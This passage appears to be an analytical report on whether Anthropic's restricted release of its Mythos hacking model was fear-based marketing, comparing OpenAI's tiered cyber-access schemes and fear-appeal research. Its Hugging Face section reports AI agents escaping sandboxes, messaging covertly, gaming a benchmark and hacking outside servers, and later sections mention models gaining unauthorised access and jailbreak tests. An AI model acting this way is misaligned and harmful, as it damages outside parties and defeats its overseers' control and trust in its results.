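MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought the replications had made withholding the model pointless. But Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which OpenAI belonged to, called the staged release "a useful experiment". OpenAI published the full model in November 2019, partly to give other developers a complete test case of a staged release.

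GPT-2 is an obvious precedent for people who think AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their models, but its similarity to Mythos Preview is limited. OpenAI was guessing how people might misuse a text generator, while Anthropic had a model that was already writing working exploits. The replications of GPT-2 are more relevant, because a developer that holds a model back gains only as much time as its rivals need to build something similar, which in 2019 was a matter of months.

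### Trusted Access for Cyber before the podcast

In February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, an identity-checking scheme for people doing security work. Altman wrote on X that the new GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, but said it was taking precautions.

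The public could still use GPT-5.3-Codex, with safeguards that refused clearly malicious requests and monitored for suspicious ones. Since an honest programmer and an attacker might both type "find vulnerabilities in my code", the safeguards were bound to block some legitimate work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a way for users to avoid these restrictions by verifying their identity, and an invitation-only programme for those who needed still more permissive models. The company also committed $10 million in credits for defensive work, a tenth of what Anthropic later offered through Glasswing.

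OpenAI announced a restricted model of its own on 14 April, a week after the Mythos launch and two days after Dresser accused Anthropic of "restriction" in a memo. GPT-5.4-Cyber was a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security tasks, such as analysing a compiled program without its source code. Only customers in the highest tiers of the Trusted Access for Cyber programme could use it, starting with vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

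In the same announcement, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI said it was expanding the wider programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and preferred identity checks and objective criteria that it could gradually automate. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) explained in a blog post with the same title that users could verify themselves with a photo of a government ID. He had missed the programme's launch in February and found the new announcement difficult to follow.

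When Core Memory released the episode on 21 April, OpenAI already had a model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, that only customers it approved could use. Altman discussed the 10 April attack in the interview, so he must have recorded it after that date. He almost certainly knew about GPT-5.4-Cyber when he joked about a seller who picks his customers.

### Altman's post of 30 April and GPT-5.5-Cyber

Nine days after the podcast came out, Altman announced on X that OpenAI would start giving GPT-5.5-Cyber to "critical cyber defenders" within days. The post, which Neowin reproduced, also said that OpenAI would work with the government and others to "figure out trusted access for cyber". TechCrunch responded at once with *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too*, which said that Altman had "trash-talked" Anthropic for gatekeeping and was now doing the same.

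OpenAI opened the preview to defenders of critical infrastructure on 7 May. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described three levels of access, using as an example a serious published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to provide an exploit and offers something safer, such as a tool for checking whether a site runs the flawed version. A user with Trusted Access gets the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but the model still refuses to run the exploit against a live website. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber will do that.

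Even GPT-5.5-Cyber was supposed to refuse some tasks, including writing malware and stealing passwords, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). This first version differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in refusing less, and OpenAI said it wasn't meant to be much more capable.

"The same" was therefore an exaggeration. In May anyone could use GPT-5.5, with safeguards blocking dangerous requests, whereas the public couldn't use Mythos Preview at all. But OpenAI still chose who could use its least restricted model, and Altman had ridiculed Anthropic for doing that.

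On 22 June OpenAI released a fuller version of GPT-5.5-Cyber that was more capable as well as more permissive. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) said that such abilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few", while describing the launch as a "continued limited release to trusted defenders".

### Which scheme was broader?

| | Anthropic: Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing | OpenAI: Trusted Access for Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber |
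|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | No regular way to apply in spring 2026 | Individuals and organisations doing defensive work; approved users could ask for the higher tiers |
| Who chooses | Anthropic | OpenAI, with automated identity checks for individuals at the lower level |
| What is unlocked | Mythos Preview, for security work only | GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals; at the top level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which can test exploits on live systems with permission |
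| Price | Up to $100 million in free credits, then $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens | $10 million in free credits; about $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5; no separate price announced for GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| How fast access widened | About 50 organisations in April, about 150 more in June | Pilot in February; expansion to thousands of people and hundreds of teams announced in April; GPT-5.5-Cyber still limited in June |

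The GPT-5.5 price follows from OpenAI's statement in June that a new model costing $2.50 and $15 was half the price.

OpenAI's access route was broader in practice. A security researcher without connections could apply through a form, while organisations that wanted Mythos Preview had to lobby Anthropic. OpenAI also did more for some of the people Glasswing had served badly. More than 30 open-source projects, including Daniel Stenberg's curl, joined its Patch the Planet scheme, which pays security researchers to check reports and patches before they reach the maintainers.

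But these numbers exaggerate the difference. OpenAI's "thousands" covered everyone in Trusted Access for Cyber, many of whom would have had only the ordinary model with fewer refusals. OpenAI did not say how many people had GPT-5.5-Cyber, the fairer figure to compare with the roughly 200 organisations in Glasswing. OpenAI also took a smaller risk, because GPT-5.5 was well behind Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

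OpenAI's wider access tier barely increased its general model's compliance with the most dangerous requests. In August the company renamed its levels Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, and Daybreak Red, for advanced work such as developing exploits. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of how often OpenAI's models complied with requests such as those for exploit chains and login bypasses. The new GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only in Red, complied with 95%. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, complied with 2% in Blue and 1.5% with no special access. Both individuals and organisations could get into Red, but they needed OpenAI's approval.

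Companies that wanted to build OpenAI's abilities into their own security products also needed approval from a human reviewer. OpenAI invited them to submit a form and said it would contact those that were "a good fit". This process is much closer to Anthropic's selection of partners than to an automatic ID check.

The two companies disagreed most about filters. OpenAI relied on them to release GPT-5.5 to the public, while Anthropic said in April that its own weren't ready. Altman could have made the narrower, testable criticism that Anthropic was being too cautious about filters.

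Some of OpenAI's later results favour caution. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to everyone in July, was much easier to trick than its successor Astra, released in September. In OpenAI's test of cyber jailbreaks, which are tricks meant to get forbidden hacking help out of a model, Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%. OpenAI has other layers of protection to catch what a model lets through, so Sol's score does not mean that four in ten attacks would have worked on the public version.

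### Why OpenAI limited GPT-5.6

In June OpenAI limited the release of an entire family of models, GPT-5.6, this time because two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

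*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reported that about 20 organisations got access on 26 June. That was less than half the number Glasswing had at launch, and OpenAI did not publish their names either. On the same day, the government allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for roughly 100 companies and agencies.

This restriction is poor evidence of hypocrisy, because Altman opposed it. He told employees in a memo that it was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) complained that the process kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and others. Both statements fit his April comments on wide releases and small groups.

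OpenAI also said in that announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol had not produced a complete exploit for Chrome or Firefox by itself, but that benchmarks couldn't capture every way people might use the model. It gave this uncertainty and the model's greater abilities as safety reasons for "a phased release". Anthropic had made a similar argument in April, with more alarming test results to support it.

The limits lasted 13 days, until OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July after government testing and several meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a source said the administration had approved the launch, while a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted". If the official was right, OpenAI was free to refuse the request. But the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, so refusing would have been a considerable risk.

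### The break-in at Hugging Face

That July, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 real flaws, and had turned off many of the safeguards it uses for customers. The agents, copies of a model working through tasks by themselves, were supposed to stay in separate sandboxes with no internet access.

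OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reconstructs the incident. The sandboxes could reach an internal service for downloading software packages. During training in May, agents found that they could use this service to leave files for one another and to send requests to the internet. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July after heavy agent activity crashed it, but by 8 July agents had found new ways to do both. Some were stuck on ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved and started looking for answers elsewhere. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face passwords that users had exposed online. Over the next few days, other agents used two zero-days to run commands on Hugging Face's servers and steal more passwords.

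Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had used the improvised message board. Within four hours, they had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. According to OpenAI, that effort was pointless because its version of the test never checked for the kind of cheating the agents were trying to hide.

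OpenAI had missed several warning signs. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and an internal team had noticed the message board in late May. On 21 July, Altman acknowledged "a significant security incident" in a statement quoted in Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). In August, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

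In April Altman said he was confident in OpenAI's policies and safeguards. The break-in undermines that claim, but mostly as it applies to the company's own laboratory. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have stopped the attack. The attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, although agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private data. Choosing customers more carefully would therefore not have prevented it. Any company that keeps a powerful model to itself, whether OpenAI or Anthropic, still has to contain it.

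The incident also makes it harder for Altman to suggest that Anthropic inflated the danger of hacking by AI. By late August, OpenAI was saying publicly that its models could find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems, and that many other models would soon be able to do the same.

### Astra and the cryptography statement

The closest parallel with the Mythos launch came in September. OpenAI had said in August that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its next model, Astra, and it paused some work on the model while it tightened security. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the rating. A model rated critical can, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra had broken out of a browser's sandbox and run commands on the host computer.

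OpenAI then said that a small group of testers would be the first to get the full ability for advanced security work, followed by Daybreak Blue customers. It admitted that the limits would stop some defenders from doing legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) noted that the move echoed Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos.

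A cynic could apply Altman's joke to the GPT-6 Astra launch almost word for word. OpenAI had announced that it had built something dangerous, and it was offering protection to customers it approved. Its August announcement of GPT-5.6-Cyber had also warned defenders that they had "a narrowing window to prepare" before presenting the product. The real difference is that OpenAI planned to widen access sooner. Ordinary paying customers were due to get the safeguarded Astra within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), while the public waited 63 days after the launch of Glasswing for a safeguarded Mythos-class model.

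On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint warning that they had found weaknesses in cryptography, the methods that keep messages and payments secure. They said they had restricted access to the findings. They had also told the government and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research, but they announced no pause. Outsiders had to take much of this on trust, as they had in April with the unpatched flaws Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found. This time OpenAI was also asking to be trusted, and neither company was offering a product as the remedy.

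### Hypocrisy and truth

Altman does not appear to have withdrawn or explained his remark about fear-based marketing. In November he criticized Anthropic on different grounds, saying he didn't know whether its approach to AI was safe. He may believe both criticisms, since a company can exaggerate a danger in its advertising and still be reckless. But someone who worries that Anthropic is carelessly building dangerous models has less reason to mock its warnings.

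The charge of hypocrisy is fair when applied to Altman's joke. He ridiculed a seller who warns of a danger and picks his customers, a week after OpenAI had limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to customers it vetted. OpenAI later did much the same with stronger models. The charge is less fair to his position as a whole, because he had said on the podcast that companies would have to release some very dangerous models differently, and OpenAI did give more people access more quickly than Anthropic did.

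OpenAI's warnings and restricted releases don't settle whether Altman was right about Anthropic. He criticised Anthropic for scaring people, then OpenAI found similar risks and limited access to verified users, so readers can reasonably ignore his objections to how Anthropic presented Mythos. They still need to test Mythos to find out whether Anthropic exaggerated, and to look at the company's own behaviour to learn its motives.

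OpenAI limited its models' hacking abilities even though its business did better when more people used them, which suggests that its staff also thought the danger was real. Trusted Access for Cyber began two months before Mythos, so it can't have been an attempt to copy the attention Mythos got, though OpenAI's other restrictions could have been. OpenAI's behaviour provides almost no evidence about Anthropic on the question of control. The hidden filter that Anthropic put on AI research in Fable 5 would be just as awkward for Anthropic if OpenAI had never restricted anything.

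## Can a sincere warning also be marketing?

Psychologists have studied fear appeals, messages that use fear to persuade people to act, since the 1950s. In the "fear-based marketing" that Altman described, the action is buying something. The research helps explain how the Mythos launch could have affected its audience. It can't show whether Anthropic meant what it said, because honest people use fear appeals too. For example, health departments use them to warn smokers about the real risk of cancer.

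### How a fear appeal works

A frightening message can stress the severity of a threat (how bad the harm would be) or the listener's susceptibility (how likely the harm is to reach them). *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) illustrates susceptibility with two messages to women about breast cancer. Both said that one in fourteen women would develop the disease, but only the second added that the reader ran that risk too.

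People also have to believe that the remedy works (response efficacy) and that they can use it (self-efficacy). For example, a smoker may be certain that quitting would save her life but equally certain that she can't quit.

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte combined these ideas in the extended parallel process model. In this model, people who see little threat ignore the message. People who feel threatened consider the remedy, and if they think it works and they can carry it out, they deal with the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. Otherwise they deal with their fear, by avoiding the subject, playing down the risk or rejecting the message. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, a study of college students, calls these two reactions "danger control" and "fear control".

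Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 articles on fear appeals, with 248 samples and 27,372 people. On a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour, the average effect was 0.29 standard deviations (d = 0.29). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a fear appeal was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2015) that the effect was "still small". She added that many of the studies compared more frightening messages with less frightening ones, so they did not necessarily compare frightened people with calm ones.

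Fear appeals worked better when they included a statement that the remedy worked or that people could carry it out, as Witte's model predicts. Messages without such a statement were less effective but didn't backfire.

Fear also seems to change people's attitudes more than their behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and got people talking and looking for information. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found no difference in how many people got a tetanus vaccine. The review cites a similar pattern in advertising, where emotional appeals raise people's opinion of a brand more than their intention to buy it.

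### The Mythos launch as a fear appeal

Anthropic's April announcement had every part of a fear appeal. The threat was severe, because the model could find serious software flaws and write working exploits for them. It was also personal, because Anthropic said the model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and readers were almost certainly using one of them. The remedy was to let defenders find and fix the flaws first, and free credits made that practical for the organisations in Project Glasswing.

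Everyone else heard about the threat but couldn't use Mythos. Witte's model predicts that people in that position are more likely to play the danger down, which might explain some of the scoffing in April. But it would be unfair to dismiss all the critics this way. Daniel Stenberg, for example, criticised the hype only after his team had checked Mythos's findings in curl.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear appeals work better when they recommend a one-time action rather than a repeated one. If that holds for companies, alarm about Mythos would be more effective at getting them to join a programme than to install patches every week for years. However, most of the research is about individuals and their health, and a bank's security department may react differently.

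Mythos is unusual because it is both the threat and the remedy. Unlike a health department warning about lung cancer, Anthropic sells the product it is warning about. Its report that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD showed both how dangerous the model could be and how good it was at its job. Anthropic could have chosen a duller tone or a less misleading number than 181 Firefox exploits, but it couldn't have described the danger honestly without also advertising the product. We therefore can't tell from the announcement whether Anthropic wanted to warn people, sell to them, or both.

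The warning's effect on sales is also unclear. Anthropic's revenue rate had already more than tripled between the end of 2025 and the day before the launch, so the launch can't explain that growth. Mythos Preview brought in little revenue at first because of the free credits. If the advertising research applies here, the launch probably did more for Anthropic's reputation than for its immediate sales.

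### Danger as proof of power

Michael Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that warnings about AI help to sell it by making it sound powerful. He joked that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely answer some of your emails. He argued that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause human extinction.

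Serazio was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon had written that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio replied that a warning could be both alarmist and advertising. He counted Coxon's warning as part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", even though Coxon was attacking the company. His argument is about the effect of warnings and provides no evidence about motive, because on this view even an opponent of AI companies advertises for them by calling their products dangerous.

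The argument applies better to Mythos than to warnings about extinction. A bank that hears a model can break into Linux learns something specific about how well the model handles code, but a general warning that AI may end humanity doesn't help it judge whether the model can do routine work such as managing a spreadsheet.

One reply is that talk of danger puts most customers off. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, described how airlines learned to keep any hint of danger out of their advertising. By the 1930s they had unwritten rules against pictures of mountains, night flights, large bodies of water and maintenance work, because each might make people think of a crash. In her view, Anthropic's talk of safety reassures engineers, corporate buyers and investors, who see it as diligence, but leaves the general public thinking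 that all AI is dangerous.

Gioino cites polls showing that distrust of AI has grown, but the polls don't show that Anthropic caused it. The comparison with airlines fits chatbots better than Mythos, because passengers want an uneventful flight, while security teams want a tool that can break things. If Gioino is right about corporate buyers, fear could still be good marketing for Anthropic, since it was trying to reach those customers with Mythos.

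In July 2026, Anthropic ran a television commercial with frightening images during the World Cup quarter-final between Argentina and Switzerland. According to *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026), it opened with a burning house, and voices asked whether AI could be trusted and who would hit the brakes. The second question led into a shot of hundreds of headstones. The tagline was "There's hope in hard questions." Altman wrote that he had thought the commercial was satire.

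This commercial fits the phrase "fear-based marketing" better than the Mythos launch does. The April announcement contained information that companies needed, whereas the commercial mostly used people's fears to improve their opinion of Anthropic. Because the commercial came out almost three months after the podcast, it doesn't prove Altman right about Mythos, but it shows that Anthropic's marketing staff were willing to use fear.

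### Fear as a way to get favourable rules

Another theory is that AI companies frighten governments into passing rules that large companies can afford and small competitors can't. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" for an industry bending regulation to its own benefit. David Sacks attributed this motive to Anthropic when he accused it of fear-mongering in October 2025. A year later, the technology writer Brian Merchant made a related argument in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (Merchant, 2026), writing that the extinction narrative was leaving Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit".

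Dario Amodei rejected the charge in a long post on X on 15 August. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that Amodei accepted that AI tends to concentrate power, but blamed the technology, because models improve as companies spend more on building them. He said Anthropic had supported policies that would slow the leading companies and give smaller rivals an advantage. He also supported a body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is private and industry-funded, so a sceptic might reasonably worry about who would run an AI version.

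In October the press obtained a draft AI bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and apparently made it very hard for the federal government to block an AI system. He thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law.

The draft bill is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic always lobbies for safety, but it doesn't fit Sacks's theory very well. A company that wanted fear to produce heavy regulation would have no reason to make it so hard for the government to block a model. The bill reads more like ordinary self-protection by a company that had lost two products to a government order in June. That order also counts against the theory, because officials who had listened to Anthropic's warnings for months used their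 power against Anthropic.

### A routine, or a convenient belief

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the alarm is a routine, which he summed up as "scare, hype, release" in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. He pointed out that some of the people who had announced GPT-2 at OpenAI in 2019 were now running Anthropic. He wrote that the world hadn't ended, so Anthropic had added some guardrails and started selling a model it had called too dangerous to release. He thought Anthropic had "played the media like a fiddle".

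Marcus is right about the sequence, but an honest company would follow it too. If it thought a model was dangerous, it would say so, hold the model back while it worked on safeguards, and then release it with them. The way to tell a sincere warning from mere marketing is to check whether the safeguards did anything. Fable 5's filters blocked hacking so broadly that they also got in the way of legitimate security work, which suggests they weren't just for show.

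Marcus also claimed that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the Mythos panic. He gave no figures, and investors had another good reason to pay more because the company's revenue was growing fast.

A subtler version of the criticism accepts that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that their belief in their own commitment to safety lets them pursue the company's interests so aggressively. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Thompson (2026) thought it even gave them licence to challenge the US government. Leaders who are convinced that the world is safer with their company in the lead can come to see winning customers, raising money and beating OpenAI as safety work.

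This is the hardest account to test, because it predicts much of the same behaviour as sincerity. It also doesn't require anyone to conspire or lie. Its weakness is that it could apply to almost anyone who earns a living from something they believe in, including doctors. A pattern of Anthropic changing its beliefs about safety whenever they become expensive would count in its favour.

### Scott Alexander's case against a plot

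In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026), who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, says he thinks the theories of a corporate plot are clearly false. He first argues that experts with no company to promote are just as worried. He cites a survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, have both campaigned on the danger. Others gave up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares.

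His second argument is that the leaders held these views before they had anything to sell. Amodei took part in a recorded debate about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he mainly worked on safety, and he worried that companies would neglect safety as they raced each other. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed that AI companies form a coalition to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, who later appeared with Altman on Core Memory, kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

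Finally, Alexander argues that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". Anthropic's experience in 2026 partly supports him. Its warnings may have impressed corporate buyers, but they also attracted protesters and helped persuade officials that its models were dangerous enough to ban.

These arguments make it very unlikely that Anthropic invented its fear of AI to sell products. But they are mostly about extinction, while Altman was talking about a hacking model. Amodei could have worried about superintelligence since 2013 and still have let his company oversell Mythos in 2026. A company can also use a long-held fear in its marketing, just as a dentist who has always hated tooth decay can put a frightening picture of it in his advertisements.

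Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, says he isn't worried about extinction. Alexander notes that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion, so anyone who dismisses Amodei's opinion because of his business has to dismiss LeCun's too. People can also agree with LeCun without accusing Anthropic of lying, since its leaders could be sincere and wrong. The claims about Mythos are a separate question, because outsiders have tested its ability to write exploits.

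### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied directly to Altman's podcast remarks. Amodei's August post came closest, addressing the general complaint that he frightens people. Ma reports that Amodei denied being too negative, said he had written as much about AI's benefits as its risks, and blamed social media clips for making him sound gloomier.

Amodei agreed that the public had a bad opinion of AI but blamed "a crisis of trust" that had been building for decades. He said people suspect that companies and governments are always looking for a new way to cheat them, so they would dismiss an advertisement promising that AI will cure cancer. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote. He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they hadn't yet delivered the benefits they promised.

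He also said that being honest about risk was right in itself and no worse for public trust than ignoring the risks, perhaps better. This makes it harder to treat his warnings as a sacrifice, because he thinks honesty may gain the public's trust.

Anthropic's wider strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top", is to show that a company can build AI responsibly and succeed, so that its rivals have to follow. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that the company wanted "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". Companies compete on things that customers care about, so this strategy works only if safety helps to sell the product. By Anthropic's own reasoning, then, a sincere warning can also be good marketing.

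### Telling sincerity from salesmanship

An action is evidence of sincerity only if a sincere company would be more likely to take it than a cynical one. Suppose you start out thinking Anthropic is equally likely to be sincere or cynical. You also think a sincere company would hold back a model like Mythos 90% of the time, and a cynical one, tempted by the publicity, 30% of the time. Learning that Anthropic held the model back should then raise your confidence in its sincerity from 50% to 75% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3)). If a cynical company would have held it back 80% of the time, because it was short of servers anyway, your confidence should rise only to about 53%. These numbers are invented, but they show why Anthropic's other reasons for an action matter so much.

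Anthropic's main evidence of sincerity is the money it gave up. On 21 October, Amodei listed nine decisions from the past year that he said had been costly and had made AI safer. He was answering Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had listed nine things he disliked. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Mythos was on Amodei's list. Anthropic had models of that class in February but didn't make them generally available until June, and Amodei thought the delay had probably used up much of a several-month lead.

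The four-month delay is some evidence of sincerity, but not strong evidence. Companies need time to test any new model before they sell it, and Anthropic was also short of computing power, so some of the delay was probably not a sacrifice.

Other items on the list are harder to explain as marketing. Amodei said rivals use Anthropic's strict biology filters as a selling point against it, and the company refuses to sell to firms under Chinese control. It also refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February, after that refusal, President Trump said he had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the dispute also led to the Pentagon's supply-chain label. A company that cared only about sales would probably have given in, but Anthropic's willingness to lose business over a principle doesn't show that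 it described Mythos accurately.

Mowshowitz accepted that these decisions had substantially hurt Anthropic, and he didn't think any of them was a scheme. But he thought other considerations had forced several of them, in ways the public couldn't always see.

A sincere company should also be more willing to let outsiders check its claims. Anthropic let AISI test Mythos Preview and gave the ExploitBench team its full records. Constantin reports that in October Anthropic also said the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software. In saying so, Anthropic kept the alarm going but also told customers that it was not far ahead.

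The evidence is more mixed on whether Anthropic kept up its warnings when they began to hurt the company. In September, two months before it sold shares, Amodei warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet. He also called on companies to work together to slow AI progress. But he had softened his well-known prediction that AI could wipe out half of white-collar jobs, and Ma noted that both he and Altman had changed their message about jobs as their companies moved towards going public.

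In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) accused Amodei of dodging a question on television. By Soares's account, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei talked about Coxon's resignation instead, and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was not all that high. He has elsewhere put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, which most viewers would consider high.

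Anthropic also played down a problem with its own models. It told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were better explained by a faulty set-up than by misaligned goals. It later retreated from the letter, which was on Calvin's list, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better. The explanation may have been partly right, but a company that exaggerates danger to attract attention would be unlikely to offer it.

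### The share offering

On 26 October Anthropic published its prospectus for potential shareholders, in which it warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its risk section was about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests of their hacking ability. One used a password it found to become an administrator, collected more credentials and looked at someone's personal information.

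The filing is weak evidence that Anthropic's warnings are sincere. A company selling shares has every reason to seem safe, but American law requires it to tell investors about important risks, and investors can sue if it hides one. A cynical company's lawyers would have included many of the same warnings. Anthropic did go much further than other companies, though, and Mills called it the first company in modern history to warn of such extreme dangers when selling shares.

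Anthropic also presented its own share sale as a step towards reducing the risks of AI, as Ortutay (2026) observed in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. The founders wrote in a letter to investors that they had started the company largely to help the world get the benefits of AI and avoid its dangers. Together, the warnings and the letter are a fear appeal, because they describe a threat and present buying shares in Anthropic as a way to do something about it.

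The filing was much less useful to people who weren't buying shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that it contained little about the risks to everyone else. That is normal for a prospectus, but Anthropic says its purpose is to protect humanity, so it is fair to expect the company to say more about those risks elsewhere.

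The shares began trading on 19 November. Nolan reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day, and that its value later fell closer to $1 trillion. The warnings didn't scare off enough investors to stop the sale. Investors may have skipped the warnings as legal boilerplate or, as Serazio would expect, taken them as a sign of how powerful the technology was. The price can't show which, and it is even weaker evidence of why Anthropic had warned people about Mythos seven months earlier.

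### The November statement

The day before trading began, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology figures published the MisAnthropic Statement, which declared that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety organised it, as it had the 2023 statement on extinction that Altman and Amodei both signed. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists signatories including the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the economist Oliver Hart. Some signatories campaign for AI safety, while others want companies to build AI as fast as possible.

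The signatories accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public. Their criticism resembled Altman's, but many of them thought the danger was real and that Anthropic was making it worse, whereas his joke might lead people to conclude that Anthropic's products were less dangerous than it claimed. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) described a gap between the company's "safety" branding and its "reckless attempt" to build AI that improves itself.

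One of the organisers' three charges was that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. If that is true, it is a better example than Mythos of a company using the same danger as a warning and a selling point, because Anthropic at least kept the dangerous version of Mythos from the public while it worked on safeguards. The organisers also said that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Amodei's list is evidence against this, since it includes Anthropic's support for SB 53, California's AI safety law, and he says the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

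The remaining charge was that in February 2026 Anthropic had weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy by dropping its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. Of the three charges, this one casts the most doubt on Anthropic's sincerity. A promise to pause is stronger evidence of sincerity than a warning because keeping it could have required a large sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew the promise before having to make one. Amodei says Anthropic also first had Mythos-class models that February, though no public evidence connects the two events. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

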